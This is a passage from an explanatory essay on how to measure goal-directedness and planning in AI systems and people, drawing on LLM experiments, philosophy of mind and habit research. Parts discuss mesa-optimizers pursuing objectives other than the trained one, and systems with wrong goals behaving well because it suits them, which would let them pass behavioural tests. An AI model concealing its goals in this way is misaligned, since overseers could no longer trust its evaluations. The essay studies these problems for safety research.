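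The difficult part is finding out what a model could do. Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately in a simulated world of three to five blocks. Each measurement of a block was off by a random amount, typically around 10 per cent, and the models had the information that repeated measurements would help. In one test, a model only had to estimate the height of a block. The researchers then simulated a builder that made the same errors as the model but always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. The simulated towers showed what the model could have built with the measuring skill it had demonstrated. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or building the towers despite random disturbances.

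The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all since superseded. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once and built a worse tower than it could have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. When they had to plan and then build two towers, neither performed perfectly, but both used nearly all of their ability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were excellent builders when building was the only task, but did no better than the others on the larger task.

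The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but the encouragement did not bring it close to full use of its abilities.

A low score shows unwillingness only if the model understands how the small tasks fit together, since otherwise it could reflect poor planning. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right idea, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark also suggests that it knew what to do. But managing several subtasks at once may itself be an ability that the separate tests would miss. The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained these models to be brief, so a model that stops measuring early might be pursuing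 brevity effectively.

### No cheese, too many cheeses and two mice

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) use the same mouse in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* to argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their first case, someone takes the cheese away. Nothing the mouse does can then affect whether it gets cheese, so wandering at random is as good as any other strategy. They conclude that, without some qualification, a definition based on optimal behavior would count every mouse as pursuing the missing cheese.

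MEG avoids this result, since MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in an empty maze, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. That is correct, but it is a weak objection if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say it should. A mouse that loves cheese and one that is indifferent to it may behave alike in a maze without cheese, so telling them apart requires observing them in a maze that has some.

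The second problem is granularity, or how finely to describe a goal. The mouse might want this particular piece of cheese or any piece, and it might or might not still come if it could only eat the cheese later. An experimenter can test any one such distinction, for instance by swapping the cheese for cream cheese, but there will always be another pair of goals that both fit everything the mouse has done so far. In the grid world with the enlarged goal area, for example, the agent's behavior fitted a narrower goal than the one its designers had given it. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system's decisions affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system must appear at least as goal-directed toward that step as toward the outcome. So if eating the cheese is the only way the mouse can fill its stomach, it will seem to want the cheese at least as much as it wants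 to be full.

One reply is that an observer only needs to distinguish between goals that lead to different behavior in situations she cares about. This seems good enough for a mouse in a laboratory. It is less reassuring for an AI system that will face situations nobody has foreseen, because two goals that lead to the same behavior in every test may lead to different behavior in those situations.

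In the third case, two mice smell the same cheese and move at the same time, and each can see what the other does. Each mouse's choice depends on the other's, but the causal diagrams behind MEG don't allow loops. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing, and the second mouse has to guess which. An observer can use game theory to analyze some of these cases by looking for strategies that are best replies to each other, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. An observer could also treat the second mouse as part of the environment, as long as it behaves in a fixed way. This stops working once the second mouse adapts to the first, as people and other AI systems do.

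This is a serious practical limit, though it doesn't show that the mice have no goals. Rajcic and Søgaard would accept such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. But they argue that a score shows how well a particular kind of model fits the system, not a property of the system alone. For safety, they would rather observe AI agents in realistic simulations, although they concede that simulations based on how people use agents today may not match future use.

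### What behavior leaves open

An observer who knows what a system is trying to maximise may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this even when the system always chooses the action its world model predicts will be best, and the model correctly predicts the effects of every action in the environment where the observer watches it.

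In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and patients' blood pressure also affects their health. In the data, treatment A helps 40 per cent of patients and treatment B helps 60 per cent. The AI then moves to patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain value. Bellot and colleagues write down two world models that agree perfectly with everything in the data but disagree about the new patients:

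| Share of patients helped | Treatment A | Treatment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the observed data, according to both models | 40% | 60% |
| With blood pressure fixed, according to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With blood pressure fixed, according to the second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose B for the new patients, and an AI with the second will choose A. The models can differ because the data don't include what would have happened to a patient if their blood pressure had been different. So we can't tell which model the AI has by watching it treat the original patients, however long we watch.

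Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when an observer can rule out at least one action in this kind of new situation. Roughly, it helps if the new circumstances were already common in the data and if the observer has watched the system in several environments. But if the system learns only that something about the environment has changed, and the observer doesn't know how the system will interpret this, she can't rule out any action.

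Most of this concerns beliefs, but hidden goals make it even harder to draw conclusions from behavior. Suppose the medical AI is maximising its own notion of health, which training has shaped to resemble the intended one. If the observer knows nothing about how the two relate, she again can't rule anything out from its past behavior. If she knows that the AI's notion agrees at least 90 per cent of the time when the intended measure indicates health, she can draw some conclusions, but weaker ones than before.

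*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with the wrong goals may behave well because good behavior is useful to it. This further complicates testing for bad goals.

### Does almost anything fit some goal?

Any system can be described as having the goal of doing whatever it does, like a ball that wants to roll as balls do. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, which could be described as having the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. The paper also cites an old result from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer goals from behavior. If a system gets zero reward whatever it does, every behavior is optimal, so zero reward is consistent with any behavior.

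However, being consistent with behavior is much weaker than predicting it. Someone who assumes that a mouse is indifferent to everything has no reason to expect it to go left rather than right, so this hypothesis scores 0 under MEG. The thermostat and the ball are harder cases because their supposed goals do predict what they do, but only by restating the behavior they are meant to explain. MacDermott and colleagues accept that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the goal can be about the system's own actions, so they think scoring a language model for goals about the text it outputs would not be very informative. They instead define goals over something else, such as where the mouse ends up, and mention that one could also penalise complicated goals.

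This rules out the goal "roll as balls do", but not "get as low as possible". Suppose someone models a falling stone as choosing among four directions at every moment. The stone always goes down, as the goal predicts, so it gets the maximum score on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). To object that the stone never had four options, the observer would need to know what counts as a choice before using the measure. The stone scores this high because MEG compares the goal hypothesis only with guessing. Orseau and colleagues also compare it with mechanical explanations. Under their approach, the stone no longer counts as pursuing a goal, because physics also predicts how fast it falls and along what curve.

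The two tests work well together. It seems reasonable to attribute a goal to a system if the goal concerns something other than the system's own actions and predicts those actions better than both chance and any mechanical description of similar length. This would add the limit on objectives that Carlsmith's definition lacks. Thermostats would remain borderline cases, and an observer could still overlook the right goal or the right mechanism.

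### Is agency relative to an observer?

Someone still has to choose what to count as an action, an outcome and a simple description. Abel and colleagues argue that because of such choices, agency exists only relative to a reference frame. They use a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior in light of that goal. They argue that each of these properties depends on a choice by the observer.

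The boundary of a person holding a stick might or might not include the stick. Whether a system is the source of its actions can depend on which variables the observer includes in a causal model. Whether it has a meaningful goal depends on what counts as meaningful, as the broken thermostat shows. A fixed policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive only if a change in output counts as adapting even when the policy itself stays the same. Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, although they say their argument is philosophical and leave a formal proof to future work.

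Abel and colleagues are probably right that every measurement of agency requires choosing a frame, but it doesn't follow that all frames are equally good. Once an observer has fixed left and right as the options and cheese as the goal, a mouse that goes toward the cheese 9 times in 10 scores 0.37, whoever calculates it. Observers can also have reasons to prefer one frame. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's idea could become a principle for choosing frames by how well they predict and explain.

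Dennett's reply to this kind of worry is that useful patterns are real. He had earlier called beliefs and desires "idealized fictions" (a phrase Stich quotes) that help us calculate what a system will do. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that a pattern exists in data if the data can be described more efficiently than by listing every item, even if no one has noticed the pattern. He allowed that two people might find different patterns in the same behavior, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which of them was right.

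On this view, "the mouse wants cheese" is true in much the way that "the coastline is jagged" is true. It depends on the scale at which one looks, but at a given scale one can be wrong about it. This seems a fair answer to the objection that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. But it doesn't help an observer choose between two goals that fit her data equally well, because both patterns are then equally real in that data.

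Dennett also accepts that systems with the same pattern of behavior can work differently inside, as the list robot and the map robot do. Stich recounts Dennett's example of two robots, Ruth and Sally, that act like a woman named Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely match Mary's, while Sally uses a quite different computational strategy. From the intentional stance, all three have the same beliefs and desires. So an observer could be fully justified in saying that Sally wants to catch a train without knowing whether anything inside Sally stands for the train, or whether Sally worked out how to catch it.

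## What would make a goal, a model or a plan explicit?

Dennett could leave open whether anything inside Sally stands for the train because he thought we are often right to attribute beliefs and goals to a system even when nothing inside it spells them out. His best-known example comes from his 1977 review of a book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A programmer had complained to him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program meant "get the queen out early", and the habit came from many other computations working together.

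### Fodor's case for inner symbols

Fodor held nearly the opposite view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* quotes his slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", which means that a belief or desire can cause what someone does only if something inside that person stands for its content.

His reason was that beliefs and desires cause behavior because of what they are about. Mary walks to the refrigerator because she believes there is orange juice in it and wants some. But it is puzzling how what a belief is about could affect which muscles move. Fodor thought computers had shown how, because a symbol in a computer is a physical thing that also has a meaning. *Representation in classical computational theories* gives an example in which "P" stands for "it's raining" and "Q" for "I need to drive to work". A machine with "P"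 and "if P then Q" in its memory can write down "Q" by responding only to the shapes of the symbols, and the result still makes sense as reasoning about rain and driving.

Fodor allowed for exceptions. You probably believed that there are no elephants on Jupiter before you read this sentence, but it's unlikely that anything in your head represented that fact. He therefore applied the slogan only to states that play a part in someone's thinking. He also didn't require a system to represent the rules it follows, unless it consults them. The chess program has symbols for the positions of the pieces, but it never looks up a rule about queens, so on Fodor's view there is no reason to expect it to represent one.

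So Fodor can accept the whole story, except that he wouldn't take "thinks" literally. The disagreement matters more when something blocks the queen. A program that had the goal of bringing out its queen, and planned for it, might move a pawn to open another path, while a program with only the habit would do this by luck, if at all. The programmer's remark is a good guide to how the program usually plays, but is less reliable when an opponent blocks the queen.

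### Information that nobody wrote down

In reply to Dennett, Cummins argues in *Inexplicit Information* (1986) that a goal may be missing from a program's code and still appear when the program runs. Suppose a chess program has a general rule for setting the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece, and the conditions for the rule usually arise early in the game. The running program will then store the goal "bring out the queen", which isn't in its code. In a neural network, the trained weights are roughly like the code, and the activity they produce is roughly like the memory of a running program, so a search for goals that covered only the weights could miss some.

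Cummins then asks how a program could have the habit without ever forming the goal. One possibility is that the information lies in the order in which the program does things. He calls this control-implicit information. Suppose a delivery robot unlocks its parcel hatch only after checking that it is at the right house. Whenever it is unlocking the hatch, it has the information that the house is right, because otherwise it would not have reached that step. It doesn't need to store this as a statement.

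The queen habit could arise in a similar way. The chess program might consider its lowest-rated pieces first and turn to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with the others. If it scores moves partly by how aggressive they are, few early moves will score well, so it will often reach the queen within the first few turns, even though the search order looks like a way to hold the queen back.

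Cummins calls information domain-implicit when it lies partly in the surroundings. Suppose the list robot's entry for an address is "left, left, right, third house". This takes the robot to the house without recording where the house is. An engineer with two such entries could tell whether they lead to the same place only by following them through the town or on a map. If the city adds a side street, the entry becomes wrong although nothing in the robot has changed. Similarly, a chess program's tactics for controlling the center might allow good opponents to draw its queen out. Cummins remarks that getting the queen out would then really be the opponent's goal.

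His last kind of information is in the instructions a system carries out. A robot might have the instruction "at a barrier, turn round and take the next left". Another might store the fact that the bridge is closed and work out what to do about it. Both avoid the bridge, but only the robot with the stored fact can conclude that tomorrow's route to a different address won't work if it crosses the same bridge. Cummins says that a program following an instruction no more believes it than a rubber band believes that it should stretch when pulled. To believe something, a system must at least have a representation that it can use as a premise in reasoning and revise in response to evidence.

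This distinction matters for planning because a fact about the bridge can be part of a model that the robot uses to compare routes, while the instruction affects what the robot does only at a barrier.

### How far is the information from being explicit?

Dennett later gave his own classification in *Styles of Mental Representation* (1982). *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes its strict definition of explicit information. Under this definition, information is explicit only if there is a physical structure in the functionally relevant place in the system, the structure has an interpretation, and the system has some mechanism for reading it.

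Dennett calls information "implicit" if it follows logically from what is explicit, which is narrower than the usual meaning, and "potentially explicit" if the system could actually derive it. Suppose the map robot has 20 parcels to deliver and looks for the shortest round by trying every order. The best order is implicit because it follows from the map. But it is not potentially explicit for this robot, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders to try, which would take about 77,000 years at a million a second.

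According to Chandler, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh counts information as explicit only if a system can access it in a fixed time, however much else it has stored. On this view, even the shortest route to one address isn't explicit until the robot has worked it out.

Dennett's remaining category is "tacit" information, which a system acts in accordance with but never writes down. A pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without looking them up. Every system must have some tacit abilities, because a system that had to consult a rule before each step would also need rules for consulting rules, and so on forever.

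Chandler would count the queen habit as a tacit desire. He proposes that an organism tacitly wants whatever its behavior has the function of bringing about. For example, a fungus that strangles roundworms can be said to want to kill them. But the proposal fits the chess program only if someone designed it to bring its queen out early. If the habit is an accident, as in Cummins's examples, bringing out the queen isn't a function of anything the program does.

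Even a program that searches explicitly has much tacit knowledge. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, considers a case where AlphaZero prefers one chess move to another because of a tree search 200 moves deep. Some variable in the program presumably records which move it chose, but nothing smaller than the whole system and everything it computed may represent the reason the move is better.

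### A strict definition and what it buys

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the strongest modern case for requiring explicitness. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it physically runs. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it, rather than the cap itself, searched for a way to do this.

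Because the definition is strict, researchers know to look for a process that generates options and a function that scores them. The list robot has neither. The definition also excludes trivial goals, such as the ball's goal of rolling as balls do. Hubinger and colleagues concede that a bottle cap has a similar "behavioral objective", but nothing inside the cap uses it to choose anything.

The definition also lets us distinguish a system's goal from the one its developers trained it on. Training is a search through possible values of the network's parameters, and its criterion is the "base objective". If the trained network also searches, it has its own criterion, which Hubinger and colleagues call the "mesa-objective" ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta").

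Suppose developers train a system to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. The system may end up searching for routes to doors, or for routes to red things. It would get a perfect score in training with either objective. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, a system that searches for routes to red things will go skillfully to a red object.

Hubinger and colleagues, though, are worried about any system that steadily pursues an unsafe objective. They assume that a system which searches will have a coherent objective, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one. A system that had learned to turn toward red things at every junction, without comparing routes, would also end up at the wrong object. So their definition describes one mechanism that could produce the danger, and there may be others.

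The map robot ought to be an easy case, but it also raises a difficulty. It searches, and it stores the length of each route it considers, but its preference for short routes may consist entirely of an instruction to keep the smaller of two numbers. By Cummins's standard, the robot would then carry out this preference without representing it. Hubinger and colleagues surely mean to include such programs, so by "explicitly represented" they must mean something weaker than Cummins would, perhaps that the program has a separate part that does the scoring.

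### Ngo's objection

Richard Ngo, a researcher who writes about AI risk, calls the definition a promising start but finds the idea of explicit representation "tricky". He asks what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He also objects that the definition groups human planners with gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks through small local adjustments.

The first objection is harder to answer for a trained network than for the map robot, because no line of code in the network does the scoring. We can judge how serious the objection is by asking what an explicit goal in a network would have to be like.

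A goal, model or plan wouldn't need its own location to be explicit. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses work by Templeton and colleagues (2024) on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. They found a pattern of activity, spread over many units, that appeared when a text or picture concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. The researchers could identify and change the pattern even though it had no units to itself.

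Being able to read a goal with a simple probe is neither necessary nor sufficient for the goal to be explicit, because Dennett's definition requires the system itself to be able to read it. Training a probe for goals is also difficult because researchers need correctly labeled examples. They can check whether a square on a game board holds a black piece, but as Chalmers notes, it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals without independent information about what the goals are. In the mazes with red doors, the same examples would fit both "heading for a door" and "heading for something red".

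A thermostat with a dial has an explicit set temperature, although it uses the setting for only one comparison. It therefore seems too strict to require that several processes use a goal, in line with Cummins's idea that a belief is available for reasoning in general. Wide use also comes in degrees, since a system can use a fact for some purposes and not others. Meng and colleagues (2022) edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and Chalmers reports that it then also advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. But the edited model didn't continue the text "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

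A better requirement is that someone could change the goal without changing the rest of the system. Turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature it aims for but leaves its thermometer and heater as they were. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) made a similar edit to the board information inside a network that plays the board game Othello. They changed the internal pattern for a black piece on one square into the pattern for a white piece, and the network began to make moves that suited the altered board. An edit that changed only a system's goal would make it pursue something else with the same skill and knowledge of the world.

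Ngo is right that the phrase is unclear, but this reading seems to give Hubinger and colleagues most of what they need. It covers the map robot, because an engineer can replace "shortest" with "fastest" without changing the map or the search. In principle, it also separates the maze system that searches for routes to red things from the one that has merely learned to turn toward them. A single change could redirect the first system's whole search to doors, while the second may have nothing to change except a large number of separate reactions. In practice, a failed edit proves little, because the goal may be missing or the researchers may not have found the right pattern.

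### Keeping a log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers proposes "propositional interpretability", which means working out from a system's mechanisms what it believes, what it aims at and how confident it is. This requires more than knowing which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the complete proposition, we still wouldn't know whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or is only supposing it.

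The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's most important attitudes. In Chalmers's example, a chess program has the goal of winning and judges with 80 per cent confidence that moving its queen to f8 will win, so it adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. A full log would be impossible, since anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it. Chalmers suggests logging only currently active attitudes, which would be found in a network's activity, and leaving out dormant ones, which would be found in its weights.

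To decide what a state represents, he draws on two ideas shared by many philosophical theories: information (what the state correlates with in the world) and use (what the state leads the system to do). Probes mostly measure information, and causal interventions mostly measure use. A goal depends especially on use. Roughly, a system wants an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring that outcome about were its beliefs true.

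Current methods are a long way from producing such a log. Probes and edits like the Eiffel Tower one handle a single prepared statement at a time. The method that found the Golden Gate Bridge pattern needs no prepared list, but it mostly finds concepts and may not be able to find goals. Language models that reason in writing already produce something like a log, but it omits a lot and is often inaccurate about how they reached an answer.

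Chalmers thinks it can be useful to describe a system in terms of beliefs and desires even if it has no language of thought and its architecture isn't built around them. In this he is closer to Dennett than to Fodor. But Dennett's chess program has a habit of getting its queen out early, and a log of its active attitudes would have no entry for this because the program is never in a state with that content. A developer who read the whole log might not predict the habit. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises a similar problem for the idea of making a model safe by listing everything it represents and checking the list. Such a list can reveal a worrying goal, but it can rule one out only if everything the system pursues is explicit, and the essay points out that even bacteria pursue reproduction quite effectively without representing it.

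### Grades of explicitness

It therefore seems better to treat explicitness as a matter of degree, and to grade it by what someone would have to change to get different behavior. For a delivery robot's route, the grades might look like this:

| Grade | What the robot has inside | What an engineer must change to reroute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disposition | Reactions to each junction, but no state that stands for the route | The reactions, by retraining the robot or rewriting its instructions |
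| Derivable plan | A map and a destination, from which it could work out the route | The map or the destination |
| Entangled plan | A state that stands for the coming turns and guides the steering, but overlaps with other information | That state, with a risk of side effects |
| Separately editable plan | A state for the route in which each turn is distinct | A single turn |

The table leaves out patterns that a probe can read but that have no effect on the steering.

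Fodor's slogan would require at least an entangled plan before we could say a plan caused the robot to turn left. Carlsmith sets no minimum for how explicit the plan must be, and requires only that the robot's choices depend on information about where its actions lead.

A system can also have different grades for its goal, its model and its plan. The thermostat has a separately editable goal but no plan. The map robot has a separately editable map and, once it finishes searching, a separately editable route. But its preference for short routes exists only in an instruction, so that preference counts as a disposition on this scale, even though an engineer could change it quickly.

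## How much of what people do is planned?

Carlsmith judges machines by whether they resemble people who are planning something like a trip. But people do many things without planning them. Someone who drives to work every weekday doesn't compare routes each morning, and on a Saturday she may find herself halfway to the office when she meant to go to the beach. If much of human behavior is like her commute, it matters which human behavior we compare machines to. Psychologists have spent decades trying to tell planned actions from habits.

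### Does the action stop when the reward loses its value?

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food pellets may be pressing to get them, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger the movement because pressing has produced food before. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard way to tell which, the outcome devaluation test. Once the rat has learned to press, the experimenters take it away from the lever and make the pellets unattractive, either by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the pellets with nausea. Then they return it to the lever and count its presses. No pellets arrive during this stage, so the rat can't learn from new experience that pressing gets it something it doesn't want.

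A rat that now presses less must be combining the information that pressing produces pellets with an up-to-date evaluation of pellets. These roughly match the two parts of Carlsmith's pattern. In the classic experiments, rats with moderate training pressed less for the devalued food, but after extensive training they kept pressing, which psychologists call a habit. Extensive training doesn't always produce a habit, even in rats. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) cites many studies in which it didn't, including one in which rats learned two actions that each earned a different food.

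The rat could pass the test with only one stored association between the lever and the pellets. It wouldn't have to compare options or look more than one step ahead.

The human results are harder to interpret. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that people also form habits with training. Participants spent either one day or three pressing keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The one-day group then pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing.

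De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits in people through long training, and failed every time. Two of the attempts repeated Tricomi's experiment. In another, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to their wrists. One group had 6 training trials and the other 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students that no more shocks would come on that side, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal for that wrist. The extra training made no difference.

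Two later teams also found that the length of training had no effect. Most of their participants, in both groups, kept pressing for the snack they were full of, so the teams concluded that a single day of training may be enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspect instead that many of these people still wanted the snack. Nobody had to eat what they earned during the test, so participants might have been saving food for later or pressing because they were bored.

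To check, they replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money, then announced that one of the two would reduce the participant's earnings. Of 107 participants, 66 per cent clearly cut back on the costly item, and most of the others cut back a little. If training formed habits, people who trained longer should have been less responsive, but 40 out of 52 clearly cut back after three days of training, compared with 31 out of 55 after one. The participants who adjusted least also tended to rate the costly item as less unpleasant, which suggests that some of them had missed or misunderstood the announcement.

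*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports a similar failure with a different test, in which pressing a key starts to make the reward less likely. Participants who had trained for three days reduced their key presses just as much as those who had trained less.

People surely do have habits. Three days of pressing keys is very little practice compared with years of driving to the same office, and these participants had time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues mention experiments in which people gave habitual responses when they had to answer quickly but chose correctly when they had longer. So a person can have a habit and still be able to override it, and whether she does may depend on how much time she has.

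The dispute also shows how easily an observer can misjudge someone's goals. A participant who is stocking up for the evening seems to be acting out of habit if the experimenter thinks they no longer want the snack.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a game to measure how far people's choices are model-based and how far they are model-free. In each round, the player first picks one of two symbols. One symbol leads to a red screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue screen 30 per cent of the time, and the other has the reverse odds. On that screen, the player picks between two more options, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly during the game, so there is always something new to learn.

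The informative rounds are the ones with an unlikely transition. Suppose a player picks the symbol that usually leads to red, lands on blue, and wins. A purely model-free player becomes more likely to pick the same symbol again, because picking it ended in a win. A purely model-based player learns that the blue screen is worth more than she thought, and switches to the symbol that usually leads there. If she had put her chance of winning at 0.5 on either screen, and the win raises her estimate for blue to 0.6, the two symbols are now worth

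usually red: 0.7 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.6 = 0.53
usually blue: 0.3 · 0.5 + 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.57.

| Last round | Model-free player | Model-based player |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likely screen, win | More likely to repeat the symbol | More likely to repeat |
| Likely screen, no win | Less likely | Less likely |
| Unlikely screen, win | More likely | Less likely |
| Unlikely screen, no win | Less likely | More likely |

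The 17 participants, who played 201 rounds each, showed signs of both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the size of the effect depended on whether the screen had been the likely one. Daw and colleagues then fitted a formula that scores each symbol as

*w* · (model-based value) + (1 − *w*) · (model-free value),

and the median weights were 39 per cent model-based and 61 per cent model-free. This doesn't mean that people plan 39 per cent of the time. The formula blends both values in every choice, and the weights describe one rather artificial game.

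Brain scans didn't reveal a separate model-free system either. Researchers had linked activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to model-free learning. In this experiment, the activity reflected both model-free and model-based values, in proportions that matched those in the participants' choices.

Later work casts doubt on whether people use such a mixture. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people who received more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, a short account of the same work, explains that the new instructions told a story about causes and effects in a physical system instead of presenting abstract symbols and probabilities. Simulations showed that a player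 who relies entirely on a model but has misunderstood the game can look like a mixture of the two types, which could explain the earlier result.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, showed that small changes to the design can lead purely model-free players to produce the pattern usually taken as a sign of model-based choice. Players of the original game also had little reason to plan, since simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) showed that model-based choice did not improve performance. Someone who doesn't plan in this game may still plan when it helps.

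Sorting all choices into two types also seems too simple. The entry on action in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns against equating model-free choice with the habits of overtrained rats. The rats' habits link a situation directly to a response, whereas a model-free chooser still compares the values she has learned for her options.

Some strategies fall in between. Someone could store a prediction of where each action tends to lead in the long run, and multiply it by how much she currently values each destination. Researchers call such stored predictions a successor representation. If a destination loses its value, she changes course at once and passes the devaluation test without simulating any routes. But if a road closes, her stored predictions are out of date, and she may have to learn this from experience. She arguably fits Carlsmith's pattern when a destination's value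 changes, since she uses information about consequences to choose, but she fits it much less well when a route changes.

### How far ahead do people look?

Neuroscientists define planning much as Carlsmith does. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026) describes it as using predictive models of the environment to evaluate and select actions, and warns that other strategies can produce behavior that looks planned. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues define planning more specifically as mentally simulating the consequences of candidate actions several steps ahead.

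Researchers tried to measure how many steps people simulate in a game where two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. Their computer model of a player scores positions by the patterns of pieces on the board. It searches ahead along promising moves, drops unpromising ones, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. They adjusted the model to match a person's moves as closely as possible. Their estimate of how many steps the person simulated was the number of moves, counting both players', in the best line of play the model found.

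This planning depth was four to six moves. Among 30 people who played five sessions, it rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their playing strength rose by about 90 points on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute about 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

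The rise is better established than the figure of four to six, which is higher than players' own reports and earlier studies suggest. The model plans the later moves in a line only loosely, and it often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing. A version that stops earlier gives lower estimates. The model's search also predicted how long people took over a move (a correlation of 0.35) and which squares they looked at (0.54), which is some independent evidence that people do something like this search.

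Planning depth depends on the task and on how researchers measure it. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), for example, people trace a path through a grid to collect gems, and depth is the number of gems, from one to eight, that they must consider before setting off.

In an unfamiliar game, people seem to look less far ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, tested over 1,000 people on 121 board games, almost all new to them. Their model of a beginner searches only one step ahead and favours moves that advance its own goal or block the opponent's. It generally captured how first-time players moved. In one experiment, 238 people judged how likely the first player was to win games they had never played. The model's estimates, each based on about six quick simulated games, explained 81 per cent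 of the variation in people's average judgments across games, compared with 65 per cent for a version that searched about five steps deep and 47 per cent for one that moved at random.

Carlsmith thinks planning is most useful in situations like this. The planning that best explains the beginners' moves was very shallow, though they didn't move at random.

People also simplify a problem before they plan. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, had 161 people steer a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. Their theory is that people plan with a reduced version of the maze that contains only some of the obstacles, and that the best reduced version is the one with the highest value of

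VOR(*c*) = *U*(π_*c*) − *C*(*c*).

Here *c* is the set of obstacles a person includes, and π_*c* is the plan she would make if those were the only ones. *U*(π_*c*) measures how well that plan works in the real maze, where each step loses one point, and *C*(*c*) is the number of obstacles in the set. An obstacle is therefore worth including if planning without it would add more than one step. It may be far from the route she finally takes, because including it may have made her choose a different route.

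The ratings generally matched the theory's predictions. In a second experiment, 78 people saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which was right, and their memory also generally matched the predictions. Other participants viewed the mazes without planning, or followed a trail of crumbs along someone else's path, to test whether the results only reflected what people looked at. Their answers did not fully account for what the planners remembered.

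Ho and colleagues don't suggest that people calculate the formula. Their program finds the best set of obstacles by making a separate plan for every possible set, which means 128 plans for seven obstacles. Someone who did this would work much harder than if she had planned once with the whole maze. People must have an easier way to decide what to think about, and they can't always plan that decision first.

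### Ryle's regress

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a general argument of this kind in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He was attacking the idea that what makes an act intelligent is that the person first works out what to do and then does it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an intelligent act of planning comes before it.
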